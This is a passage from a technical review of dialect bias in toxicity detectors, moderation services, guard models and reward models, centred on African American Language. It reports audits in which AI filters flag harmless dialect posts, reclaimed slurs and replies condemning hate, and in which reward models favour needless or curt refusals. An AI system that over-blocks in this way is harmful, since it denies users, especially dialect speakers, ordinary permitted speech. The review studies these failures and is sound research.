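
Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma(C_2) = \sigma(-0.9 - C_2)$, so $C_2 = -0.45$. The answer stays on the safe side, halfway between the other answer and zero, and adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't change that.

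Still, a cost of −0.45 leaves less room for error than −0.9. Harmless answers that keep losing comparisons end up closest to the blocking threshold, where a small error in the network's score is enough to block them. If raters tended to mark down harmless texts in one dialect, those texts would be the most at risk of being wrongly blocked.

Pandit and colleagues also tested the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 answers from the chatbot that Dai's team had trained with it. The cost model classified only 94 answers as safe, and human experts agreed on 86 of those. Pandit's team had built its own cost model, an ordinary classifier trained on 2,500 answers labeled safe or unsafe, without rankings. That model classified 786 of the same 1,000 answers as safe, and the experts agreed on 714. The Safe RLHF cost model must therefore have flagged at least 628 harmless answers. One harmless reply that it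 scored as unsafe told a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick.

That is a terrible result for a filter, but the ranking term may not be the cause. The two cost models also had different base models and training data, and Pandit's team took the test prompts from its own dataset. The team also attributes the result to sensitivity to words such as "dangerous" and "unethical". The figure is hard to reconcile with the 85% or more that Dai and colleagues measured on their own data, unless the cost model performs badly on unfamiliar text. Its poor score on RewardBench's harmless questions that contain alarming words also suggests that it does.

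Dai and colleagues also tried training their chatbot with a plain safety classifier, which made it less harmless than training with the cost model did. But that experiment compared training signals. Training requires knowing which of two bad answers is worse, while a filter only has to separate safe answers from unsafe ones, so a plain classifier could well be the better choice for filtering.

Researchers have proposed other ways to anchor the scale. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) lets raters reject all the answers to a prompt, and sets zero at the value of rejecting them. A positive score then means that an answer is good enough for that prompt, but not necessarily harmless. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that no theory requires both answers in a comparison to have the same prompt. Comparisons across prompts would help put scores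 for different prompts on a common scale, but raters would have to judge, for example, whether a recipe is better than a poem.

### From a score shift to a gap in blocking

Even with a well-chosen cut-off, a filter will block one group's acceptable texts more often if they score lower than another group's. Suppose the scores of acceptable WME texts follow a normal distribution and the filter blocks the lowest 5% of them. The cut-off is then 1.645 standard deviations below the WME average. If the scores of acceptable AAL texts follow a normal distribution with the same spread but an average 0.447 standard deviations lower, the cut-off is only 1.198 standard deviations below their average. The filter would then block 11.5% of acceptable AAL texts, 2.3 times the rate for acceptable WME texts.

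In general, if the filter blocks a share $b$ of acceptable WME texts and AAL scores are $d$ standard deviations lower, it blocks this share of acceptable AAL texts:

$$b_{\text{AAL}} = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(b) + d\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of values below a given point. The table shows the formula's results for several cut-offs and shifts.

| Acceptable WME texts blocked | AAL texts blocked, shift 0.2 | AAL texts blocked, shift 0.447 | AAL texts blocked, shift 1.0 |
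|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 9.2% |
| 5% | 7.4% | 11.5% | 26.0% |
| 10% | 14.0% | 20.2% | 38.9% |
| 20% | 26.1% | 34.7% | 56.3% |

With a shift of 0.447, a lenient filter that blocks 1% of acceptable WME texts blocks about 3% of acceptable AAL texts, which is three times the rate but a gap of only 2 percentage points. A strict filter that blocks 20% of the WME texts blocks almost 35% of the AAL texts, which is 1.7 times the rate and a gap of almost 15 points. Making the filter stricter therefore lowers the ratio but widens the gap, and moving the cut-off in either direction does not remove the cause of the disparity.

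Published effect sizes often can't go straight into this formula. An auditor who scores matched pairs usually divides the average difference within pairs by the standard deviation of those differences. The formula needs the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores themselves. If both dialects have standard deviation $s$ and the scores within pairs have correlation $r$, the variance of the differences is $s^2 + s^2 - 2rs^2$, so their standard deviation is $s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. The conversion is therefore

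$$d = d_{\text{pairs}} \times \sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

The two texts in a matched pair have the same meaning, so their scores tend to be close and the differences vary little. A small but consistent shift therefore produces a large effect size. With a correlation of 0.9, an effect of 1.0 becomes a shift of 0.447, the figure used in the example. Skipping this conversion would lead to a prediction that the filter blocks 26% of acceptable AAL texts, more than twice the correct 11.5%.

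The blocking rate depends heavily on the correlation. At 0.99, the same effect of 1.0 is a shift of only 0.14 standard deviations, and the filter blocks 6.6% of acceptable AAL texts. At 0.5, the shift is a full standard deviation, and the filter blocks 26%. A dialect study that reports the paired effect size without the correlation or the raw scores doesn't contain enough information to estimate the gap in blocking.

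The spread of scores also has to be measured on the texts the filter will judge. Part of the spread in a benchmark comes from differences between prompts, as the HelpSteer2 results show. On a forum about a single topic, scores might vary much less, and the same raw difference between dialects would then be a larger shift in standard deviations. The assumption of normal scores is weakest at the low end, where the filter blocks texts. If very low scores are more common than a normal distribution predicts, the true gap could differ considerably from the one in the table.

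## What audits of toxicity detectors found

Auditing a toxicity detector is easier than auditing a reward model because the detector's score is meant to measure toxicity and there is usually a customary cut-off. An auditor can therefore count the harmless texts it flags instead of estimating their number from a shift in scores. Since 2017, researchers have used such audits to confirm that many detectors are biased against African American Language (AAL) and the names of certain minority groups. They also found that some of these detectors miss much of the hate aimed at those groups.

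### Group names as warning signs

Jigsaw, the maker of Perspective, found bias in its own early classifiers. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes how they gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

The classifiers had learned from comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages that raters had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. The version of the data that the paper studies has 127,820 comments. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About one comment in ten was toxic, so more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, and a classifier that treated the word as a sign of toxicity would have been right more often than not on this data. "Queer" and "homosexual" were also four to five times as common in toxic comments as overall. "Muslim" was twice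 as common, and "black" was only slightly more common (0.7% against 0.6%).

To measure the effect, the team wrote template sentences and filled each one with different identity terms. Some templates were harmless ("I am a ___ person, ask me anything") and others toxic ("I hate all ___"). This gave 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. Every term went into the same templates, so if a classifier made more mistakes with "gay" than with "tall", the word itself had to be the reason.

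The team then tested its explanation by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the over-represented terms. The classifier's AUC on the template sentences rose from 0.952 to 0.960. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.) The gain was small, but the added passages enlarged the training set by less than 4%. Adding the same number of random passages instead lowered the AUC to 0.946, so the imbalance in the training data very likely caused at least part of the problem.

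### Tweets in African American Language

Dialect is harder to test with templates because it involves grammar and spelling as well as single words. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) instead estimated the probability that a tweet was in AAL, using a statistical model that other researchers had built from US census data and 60 million tweets with known locations. In two widely used collections of labelled tweets, this probability correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 (about 25,000 tweets) and with the label "abusive" at 0.35 (about 100,000 tweets).

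Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets it hadn't seen. The first classifier marked 46.3% of the non-offensive AAL tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the non-offensive tweets in white-aligned English, the paper's term for language typical of white users. The second marked 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive. The first classifier made the opposite mistake more often with white-aligned English, passing 7.9% of the tweets that raters had labelled hateful or offensive, compared with 1.1% of the AAL ones.

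However, the first classifier was more accurate on AAL (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). Both results can hold only because few of the AAL tweets in that collection were labelled harmless, so mistakes on those few barely lowered its accuracy on AAL. An auditor who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier favoured AAL.

These false positive rates are also measured against the raters' labels, which may themselves be wrong. If a rater wrongly labelled a harmless AAL tweet as offensive and the classifier agreed, the classifier's prediction counted as correct. The true false positive rate for AAL could therefore be even higher.

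In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple word-counting classifier on each of five datasets, including the two that Sap and colleagues used. They ran each classifier on 1.1 million tweets from people who mostly wrote Black-aligned English and 14.5 million from people who mostly wrote white-aligned English. The table shows how often each classifier assigned its main negative labels.

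| Tweets in the training collection | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,849 | sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| 6,909 | sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 24,783 | hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 24,783 | offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| 20,360 | harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| 91,951 | hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| 91,951 | abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

The first classifier's "racist" label was the only one applied more often to white-aligned tweets (0.3%) than to Black-aligned ones (0.1%), possibly because most of the racist examples in its training data were anti-Muslim.

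Nobody had labelled these millions of tweets by hand, so the experiment can't separate wrong flags from correct ones. Davidson and colleagues accept that real differences between the two sets of tweets could explain part of the gap. But the gap appeared with all five collections. The activists who labelled one of the two smallest worked partly on tweets from the other, but the remaining three come from separate teams, so a quirk of one dataset can't be the whole explanation.

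### Telling raters about the dialect

Imbalanced data explains why detectors learned to associate "gay" with toxicity, but not why raters labelled so many tweets in African American Language (AAL) as offensive. Sap and colleagues suspected that raters misread harmless AAL as rude when they knew nothing about a tweet's author.

An experiment on Amazon's crowdwork platform tested whether information about a tweet's dialect or its author's race changes how offensive workers consider it. Three separate groups judged 1,351 tweets, with five workers from each group judging every tweet. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and the third was told to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the tweet answered "yes" in 42.5% of judgments when asked whether a tweet in African American Language could offend anyone. This fell to 33.1% with the dialect label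 and 30.1% with the race instructions. When workers were asked whether the tweet offended them personally, the share fell from 26.9% to 18.0% with the race instructions. The smaller drop with the dialect label, to 23.2%, could have been due to chance.

The same words got different labels depending on what raters knew about the author, and a classifier that sees only the text will learn whatever the raters assumed. It is less clear whether the lower figures are correct. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) adds that information about the author can sometimes strengthen raters' biases instead of reducing them. The experiment also had no reference group of AAL speakers.

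*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) compared people's toxicity ratings with their answers to questions about race, free speech and politics. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American Language (AAL) as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Perspective's scores for anti-Black texts matched these raters' scores better than other raters' scores. A detector trained on such labels would wrongly flag Black users' posts and miss abuse against them.

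Choosing raters for their expertise may not be enough to prevent racial bias. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled the 6,909-tweet dataset in Davidson's table, but the classifier trained on it still flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned tweets.

### Dialect or swearing

Sap and colleagues open their paper with two sentences they scored with Perspective. "I saw him yesterday" got a toxicity score of 6%, and "I saw his ass yesterday" got 95%. The second score is clearly wrong, because speakers of African American Language (AAL) understand the sentence as harmless. But Perspective might have given a high score to any sentence containing the swear word, in any dialect.

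Word choice may also have affected the results of the tweet studies. In Davidson's data, the reclaimed form of the n-word, spelled with an "-a", appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. "Bitch" appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%, respectively. If detectors react to such words, they would flag AAL more often even if its grammar had no effect.

Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison using only tweets that contained one of these words. Most of the gaps shrank and a few reversed, but many remained. For example, the classifier trained on the largest collection marked 7.4% of Black-aligned tweets containing "bitch" as hate speech, compared with 2.7% of white-aligned ones. They concluded that more innocuous features of AAL probably contribute to the disparity.

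That example is weaker evidence of bias in a filter than it appears, because the same classifier put nearly all the remaining tweets with "bitch" in its "abusive" category. A filter that blocked both categories would block over 99% of the tweets with that word in either dialect, and the same is true of the n-word. The gap between dialects remains in the classifiers for sexism, where a tweet is more likely to go unflagged. The one trained on the activists' labels flagged 34.9% of Black-aligned tweets with "bitch" and 29.0% of white-aligned ones.

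However, these two words can't explain most of the overall gap. The classifier trained on the largest collection flagged 28.9% of Black-aligned tweets and 14.1% of white-aligned ones as hate speech or abuse, a gap of almost 15 percentage points. The two words appeared in at most 4% of Black-aligned tweets, so they account for less than 4 of those points. The rest must come from other features, possibly other swear words, AAL grammar and spelling, or the tweets' topics. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) supports the last possibility. It sorted the largest collection by topic and found some topics strongly associated with AAL whose tweets were unusually likely to be labeled "abusive".

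A dialect can't always be separated from its vocabulary. The "-a" spelling of the n-word reflects AAL pronunciation, and many speakers use it as an ordinary word for a friend. For those speakers, a detector that reacts only to the word still reacts to their dialect. The distinction matters more to developers, because a filter that overreacts to a few dozen words needs a different fix from one that overreacts to grammar. None of these studies compared matched pairs without swearing on a large scale, which would be the clearest way to tell the two problems apart.

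### Reclaimed slurs and replies to hate

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests which uses of a word a detector misclassifies. The researchers interviewed 21 people at organisations that monitor online hate or support its victims, and turned their complaints into 29 tests with 3,728 short texts. Eighteen tests contain different forms of hate, and the other eleven contain harmless texts that resemble it, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it. Five annotators checked each text, and the researchers dropped any text on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label.

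The team tested two versions of BERT, an open language model, trained on the same two tweet collections that Sap and colleagues used. It also tested SiftNinja, a commercial filter, and Perspective, using its score for attacks on identity with a cut-off of 50%. The table shows the percentage of texts each system classified correctly.

| Test | Texts | BERT, smaller collection | BERT, larger collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
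|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless swearing | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 81 | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Neutral statements naming a group | 126 | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 133 | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Replies that quote hate to condemn it | 173 | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| All hateful texts | 2,563 | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |

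All four systems recognised harmless swearing almost perfectly but failed badly on reclaimed slurs. Perspective misclassified all 19 reclaimed uses of the n-word. Ordinary swear words therefore need not trigger a detector designed to detect hate specifically, but slurs do, even when members of the group use them among themselves. The 95% for "I saw his ass yesterday" came from Perspective's general toxicity score, which covers rudeness.

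Even a lenient detector can make this error. SiftNinja missed 91% of the hateful texts but flagged more than four out of five reclaimed slurs.

Perspective had improved on simple mentions of groups since Dixon's audit. It classified 84% of neutral statements correctly, but only 54% of positive ones such as "I love immigrants". Its accuracy hardly differed between the seven groups in HateCheck, while that of the BERT models varied much more. The model trained on the smaller collection classified 35% of the template texts about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% of the same texts about other groups. The one trained on the larger collection got only 37% right for disabled people. Since most of these texts were hateful, the errors would mainly leave women or disabled people with less protection.

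The HateCheck percentages show which mistakes a detector makes, but they don't predict its error rate on a real forum, because the test's texts average nine words and are deliberately difficult.

### Commercial services since 2025

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) audited five moderation services, from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Jigsaw, using more than five million queries. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too many reclaimed slurs, too many replies to hate, and too much harmless content related to Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed implicit hate (belittling a group without slurs or open insults), especially against LGBTQIA+ people. Because the services made both kinds of error on content about LGBTQIA+ people, changing the cut-off for flagging cannot fix both.

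Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested services from OpenAI, Jigsaw, Google and Clarifai. They compared how often each service flagged comments that mentioned different groups, and found the widest gaps between sexual orientations. OpenAI's service had the largest gaps and Google's the smallest. *Lost in Moderation*, by contrast, rated OpenAI and Amazon slightly better than the other services it tested.

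The two audits measured different things, which may explain the disagreement. Achara and Chhabra mainly compared the share of comments flagged, whether or not the flags were correct. If people write more abuse about gay people than about straight people, an accurate service would also show a gap. A second comparison, among comments with a similarly positive or negative tone towards the group, reduces this problem but does not remove it. Google's small gaps are also less impressive than they seem, because its service flagged more comments overall and some of its sixteen categories have little to do with safety. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 made some results fairer and others less fair.

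Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes ran the tweets of prominent US drag queens through Perspective in 2021, and it rated many of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade friendly mock insults to prepare each other for real hostility, and a tool that scores each tweet on its own can't distinguish the two. Hartmann's 2025 audit also cites interviews in which disabled people said wrongful removals led them to censor themselves or leave a platform, effects that counts of false positives don't measure.

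Jigsaw stopped taking new requests for access to Perspective in February and will close it at the end of 2026. Audに results were already going out of date quickly, because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues report in their 2026 review of Perspective that other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that people can still study it.

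### Guard models in eleven languages

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested whether guard models still make these mistakes, even though they build on much more capable language models. It ran HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages on two sizes of the guard model Qwen3Guard and a third guard model, PolyGuard, along with an older toxicity classifier and a plain word list. The table gives the guard models' error rates in English and in the two languages where they did worst. "Flagged" means harmless lookalikes the model flagged, and "missed" means implicit hate it let through.

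| Guard model | English flagged | English missed | Arabic flagged | Arabic missed | Hindi flagged | Hindi missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 15.0% | 43.4% | 49.7% | 22.7% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26.2% | 8.6% | 28.7% | 63.4% | 19.9% | 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% | 69.0% | 15.9% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

In English, the large Qwen3Guard did clearly better than the older classifier, which flagged 52% of the harmless texts and missed 42% of the implicit hate. PolyGuard missed almost nothing in English but flagged three in five harmless texts. The small Qwen3Guard still flagged 52% of reclaimed slurs.

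The larger models didn't help speakers of every language. Averaged over the nine other languages, AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the large one. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi, which the test writes in Latin letters, it stayed at 0.54, barely better than guessing. The large Qwen3Guard missed 77% of the implicit hate in Hindi. Because it recognised so little, it also had its lowest false positive rate there, 19.9%, and an auditor who looked only at false positives would have concluded that it treated Hindi best.

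Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that sells moderation tools, so they have an interest in showing that existing systems fall short. They also tested the guard models outside their intended use, which is judging requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy. A text full of quoted insults might look more alarming as a chatbot request than as a forum post. The error rates could well be lower with a policy written for hate speech. HateCheck has no tests for AAL grammar, so the audit doesn't measure how guard models treat the dialect.

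### Cleaning up language models

Toxicity detectors have also shaped what language models learn. Google and DeepMind have both reported using Perspective to remove text from training data, including in work by Welbl and colleagues in 2021. Such filtering removes a disproportionate amount of AAL, LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed language, according to a 2021 study by Xu and colleagues cited in Hartmann and colleagues' review. Hartmann and colleagues argue that models trained on the remaining text are worse at understanding these communities and at writing the way they do.

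One classifier in Davidson's study flagged 28.9% of Black-aligned tweets and 14.1% of white-aligned ones. If a developer used it to clean a large collection in which Black-aligned tweets were a small minority, their share would shrink by roughly a sixth. Some of the deleted tweets would be abusive, and other detectors would give other numbers, but even a detector with a modest disparity removes a lot of text when it filters a whole corpus.

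Researchers have also used Perspective to score the output of language models, including some that had been steered away from toxic wording with the help of training examples that Perspective labelled. A chatbot that had learned to avoid harmless AAL would not score worse on such a test, and would probably score better.

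## How reward models score African American Language

Toxicity detectors flag too much African American Language (AAL), partly because raters labelled harmless AAL tweets as offensive. Reward models learn from comparisons between chatbot answers, so they might not have the same problem. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) reports the main test, in which 17 reward models scored matched pairs of texts in AAL and White Mainstream English (WME). When software translated the WME texts into AAL, all 17 models scored the WME version higher. When people wrote both versions, six models scored WME higher, nine scored AAL higher and two showed no significant difference.

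### The two sets of texts

The translated texts come from RewardBench. Mire and colleagues removed the items containing computer code, which left 1,843. Software then rewrote every prompt and answer with two sets of ten rules. One set changes grammar, such as by dropping "is". Three AAL speakers had checked those rules on more than 2,500 sentence pairs and found each one at least 91.4% accurate. The other set changes spelling to reflect AAL pronunciation. Linguistics students who speak AAL had rated its output 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

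The human-written set has 2,365 pairs. Of these, 2,019 pair an AAL tweet with a crowd worker's WME rewrite, and the other 346 come from online sources and transcribed speech. None of these texts answers a question, so the reward models scored them with an empty prompt.

Twelve of the 17 models are ordinary reward models. The other five are chatbots trained with DPO, and their score for an answer is based on how much that training raised their probability of writing it.

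### Translated answers

Mire and colleagues first tested whether reward models still pick the better answer when the prompt and answers are translated into AAL. Average accuracy fell from 78% to 74%. All 17 models did worse, by 1 to 7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. The comparison assumes that translation never changes which answer is better.

They then compared the scores of the two versions of each answer. Every model scored WME higher, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03 and an average of 0.68. (These are paired effect sizes. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.)

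Every model scored answers in White Mainstream English (WME) higher than answers in African American Language (AAL), even when the prompt was in AAL. The effect sizes ranged from 0.34 to 0.85 with AAL prompts and from 0.39 to 0.96 with WME prompts, and changing the prompt's dialect moved no model's effect size by more than 0.11. If the models favored WME answers only because they matched the dialect of most training prompts, they would be expected to score AAL answers higher when the prompt was also in AAL.

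Language models show a similar tendency without a reward model. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models the start of a text in AAL, and for all six, a WME continuation was still more predictable than an AAL one. When the models had to choose between two continuations, most picked WME, though Gemma-3 chose AAL 63% of the time.

It isn't obvious that a chatbot should answer in AAL. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black Americans rated AAL written by three language models as good as or better than AAL written by people. But Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which AAL speakers found an AAL chatbot less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A developer could reasonably train a chatbot to reply in WME by default, but has much less justification for using a moderation filter whose scores depend on a text's dialect.

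### Human-written pairs

The table sets the human-written result beside the others. A positive effect size means that the WME text scored higher.

| Texts compared | WME higher | AAL higher | No significant difference | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated answers | 17 models | 0 | 0 | 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Translated answers, AAL prompt | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 to 0.85 |
| Translated answers, WME prompt | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0.39 to 0.96 |
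| Human-written texts, no prompt | 6 | 9 | 2 | −0.65 to 0.34 |

The first three rows use the same translated texts, so they don't independently confirm each other. If the translations are faulty, all three results are in doubt.

The nine-to-six split in favour of AAL also depends on counting the DPO chatbots, which include the three models that favoured human-written AAL most strongly. Among the 12 ordinary reward models, five scored WME higher, five scored AAL higher and two showed no significant difference. Their effect sizes ranged from −0.26 to 0.33 and averaged almost exactly zero. So the human-written pairs show no general bias in either direction, though some individual models lean one way.

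Mire and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate how AAL-like each human-written text was, and correlated that estimate with the text's reward score. By this measure, nine of the 17 models gave lower scores to more AAL-like texts, which looks a little more like bias against AAL. However, the matched pairs are better evidence, because the correlation compares texts with different meanings and so also picks up any differences in topic.

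### Why the results disagree

The most obvious problem is with the translations, because a reward model that gives them lower scores may be penalising errors rather than AAL. Some of the changed spellings are hard to recognise as any kind of English. In Mire and colleagues' examples, "euthanize" became "ufenize", "manage" became "manned" and "lift each other up" became "lift eat otha up". The translation rules also sometimes changed the meaning, turning "I cannot fulfill that request" into "I cannot fulfill no request".

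Estimates of how AAL-like the texts are also suggest that the reward models were not responding mainly to AAL. Translation raised the average AAL probability of the better answers only from 0.06 to 0.10, while the human-written WME texts averaged 0.19 and their AAL counterparts 0.39. The statistical model behind these estimates was trained on tweets, so it rates formal chatbot answers as less AAL-like. Even so, the translated pairs differed less in dialect than the human-written pairs and produced much larger effects.

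In RewardBench, the WME text is the original and the AAL text is the translation, while the tweets were written in AAL and translated into WME. A reward model that gave lower scores to awkward rewriting, whatever the dialect, would therefore score WME higher in the first set and AAL higher in the second. This explanation fits the direction of both results fairly well, but no one has tested it.

The effect of the empty prompt is harder to judge. Both versions of a tweet get the same prompt, so it doesn't favour either directly. But reward scores depend heavily on the prompt, and without a question the model has no basis for scoring helpfulness, so a real preference for WME could fail to show up in the scores. Mire and colleagues could have checked this by also scoring the translated answers with an empty prompt, but they don't report doing so.

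The researchers attribute the disagreement partly to the tweets, which look very different from the chatbot answers in preference data. This is a fair reason to distrust the result on human-written text as a measure of how reward models treat chatbot answers. But that result is the more relevant one for a forum filter, which would have to score this kind of text. The evidence lacks a set of prompts and answers written by AAL speakers.

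### The phone PIN and the sick dog

Mire and colleagues list eight cases in which a model ranked the answers correctly in WME and wrongly in AAL. One prompt asks for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. In WME, the reward model scored a polite refusal above the answer "1234". In AAL, it scored "1234" higher, so a system that used the scores to choose between the two answers would fail to filter out the harmful one.

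The rules changed nothing in "1234", so that answer was identical both times. The refusal had many new spellings, such as "deh owner of deh device", and the prompt had changed too. Most likely the refusal lost points and the harmful answer didn't gain any. A filter with a cut-off would score "1234" by itself, and we can't tell from this example whether that answer would get through in either dialect. Oddly, this model is one of the three that most favoured human-written AAL.

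Another prompt, worded the same in both dialects, asks where to euthanize a sick dog. In WME the reward model favoured a sympathetic answer over "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." In AAL it favoured the curt refusal, which the rules had again left unchanged. Both answers decline to say where or how to put the dog down, so the model switched from a kind refusal to a cold one, although Mire and colleagues present this as a needless refusal.

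Two of their other cases are clearer comparisons because the rules altered both answers. One reward model scored translated advice on planning a murder above a translated refusal. Another scored a refusal to explain how to "kill the lights" in a bedroom above instructions for using the switch. Mire and colleagues don't say how many of the extra errors were of each kind.

### Newer reward models

No one seems to have repeated the main experiment with newer models. Yang (2026) came closest in *The Dialect Tax*, testing ten reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, most of them more recent. Each model scored the same correct answer twice, once after a reasoning problem in WME and once after the AAL version of that problem. This measures whether the user's dialect affects an answer's score, while Mire and colleagues mostly varied the dialect of the answer itself.

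Five models scored the answer higher after the WME problem, three scored it higher after the AAL problem, and two showed no significant difference. Yang reports test statistics for 1,200 problems per model, and dividing them by √1200 gives modest effect sizes, between −0.31 and 0.42. Even the largest effect in favour of WME is well below the average of 0.68 that Mire and colleagues found when they compared translated answers with the originals.

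Which dialect scored higher also depended on the subject. Averaged over the ten models, answers to programming problems scored higher when the prompt was in WME, and answers to logic and planning problems scored higher when it was in AAL. Results also differed between two reward models from the Allen Institute for AI that were built on the same Llama model. The one built on the version before it was trained to follow instructions gave higher scores for WME prompts, while the one built on the version after gave higher scores for AAL prompts. An auditor therefore can't assume that a result for one reward model holds for closely related models, or for the same model on another topic.

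Yang also tested single words and word fragments as answers to the question of what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Those found only in the AAL texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than those found only in the WME texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The same was true of Appalachian, Chicano and Singaporean English, while for Indian English the difference was close to zero. So these reward models don't seem to use a blacklist of dialect words. Little else can be concluded from the test, because words like "Calculate" are strange answers to the question in any dialect.

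### Models that write out a judgment

Some newer reward models write an assessment before they give a score, and no study appears to have tested those for dialect bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three ordinary language models as judges, using the same 2,019 tweet pairs as Mire and colleagues. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, politeness and aggression.

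All three judges rated the AAL versions lower on the good traits and higher on the bad ones, including rudeness and aggression. The effect size for "articulate" was between 0.59 and 0.69, well above any WME preference that the 17 reward models showed on human-written text. Most of the gaps grew when the judges rated both versions of a tweet side by side, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. Some other versions of Llama did not show this increase consistently. A judge that rates one post at a time might therefore be less biased than one that compares two.

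These ratings don't measure harm, though, and a model might rate a tweet as inarticulate but harmless. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) tested toxicity ratings directly, using three small language models to rate statements in standard English and software-generated statements in ten dialects. Accuracy differed between a dialect and standard English by only 2 to 4 points on average. But that figure doesn't show whether accuracy was higher or lower on the dialects, and across all the languages tested, the models agreed with human labels only about half the time.

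Evidence on other varieties is thinner. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, found that training chatbots on preferences created gaps between English dialects, but they tested the resulting chatbots, not reward scores. No study has tested how reward models score second-language English. The nearest is *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), in which six language models rated learners' Japanese lower than native writing, much as Japanese raters did. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports that most language-model judges favour English answers over answers in other languages, and that the language of the question matters less than the language of the answer. This pattern resembles reward models' preference for WME answers to AAL prompts.

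### From scores to blocked texts

None of these studies set a cut-off on a reward model, and there seems to be no published figure for how often a reward model used as a filter blocks AAL. The effect sizes can't be converted into one without the correlation between the paired scores, which Mire and colleagues don't report. A filter with a cut-off uses only the score, so it would not distinguish a preference for WME answers from a judgment that AAL is harmful.

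The bias a developer should expect depends on where the AAL appears. If users write in AAL and the chatbot answers in WME, Yang's small and inconsistent gaps are the best guide. If the chatbot itself writes AAL, the translated answers suggest that a filter would block more of it than of WME, unless bad translation explains the effect. On a forum, the human-written pairs suggest that some reward models would score AAL lower and others would score WME lower.

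Researchers have measured blocking rates by dialect for other kinds of filter. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used a language model to rewrite 4,616 image requests in five English dialects, then ran them through text filters for image generators. One open-source filter flagged 15.6% of the harmless requests in standard English, 32.4% in AAL and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only about 8% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service instead missed more harmful requests in AAL, catching 26.9% of them compared with 30.0% in standard English.

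Kim and colleagues also controlled for unusual spelling, which the reward model study did not do. They added random typos to the standard English requests until a separate model rated them as far from the originals as the dialect versions were. Gaps of up to 28 points remained after they subtracted the effect of the typos, so unusual spelling alone doesn't explain the result for these filters.

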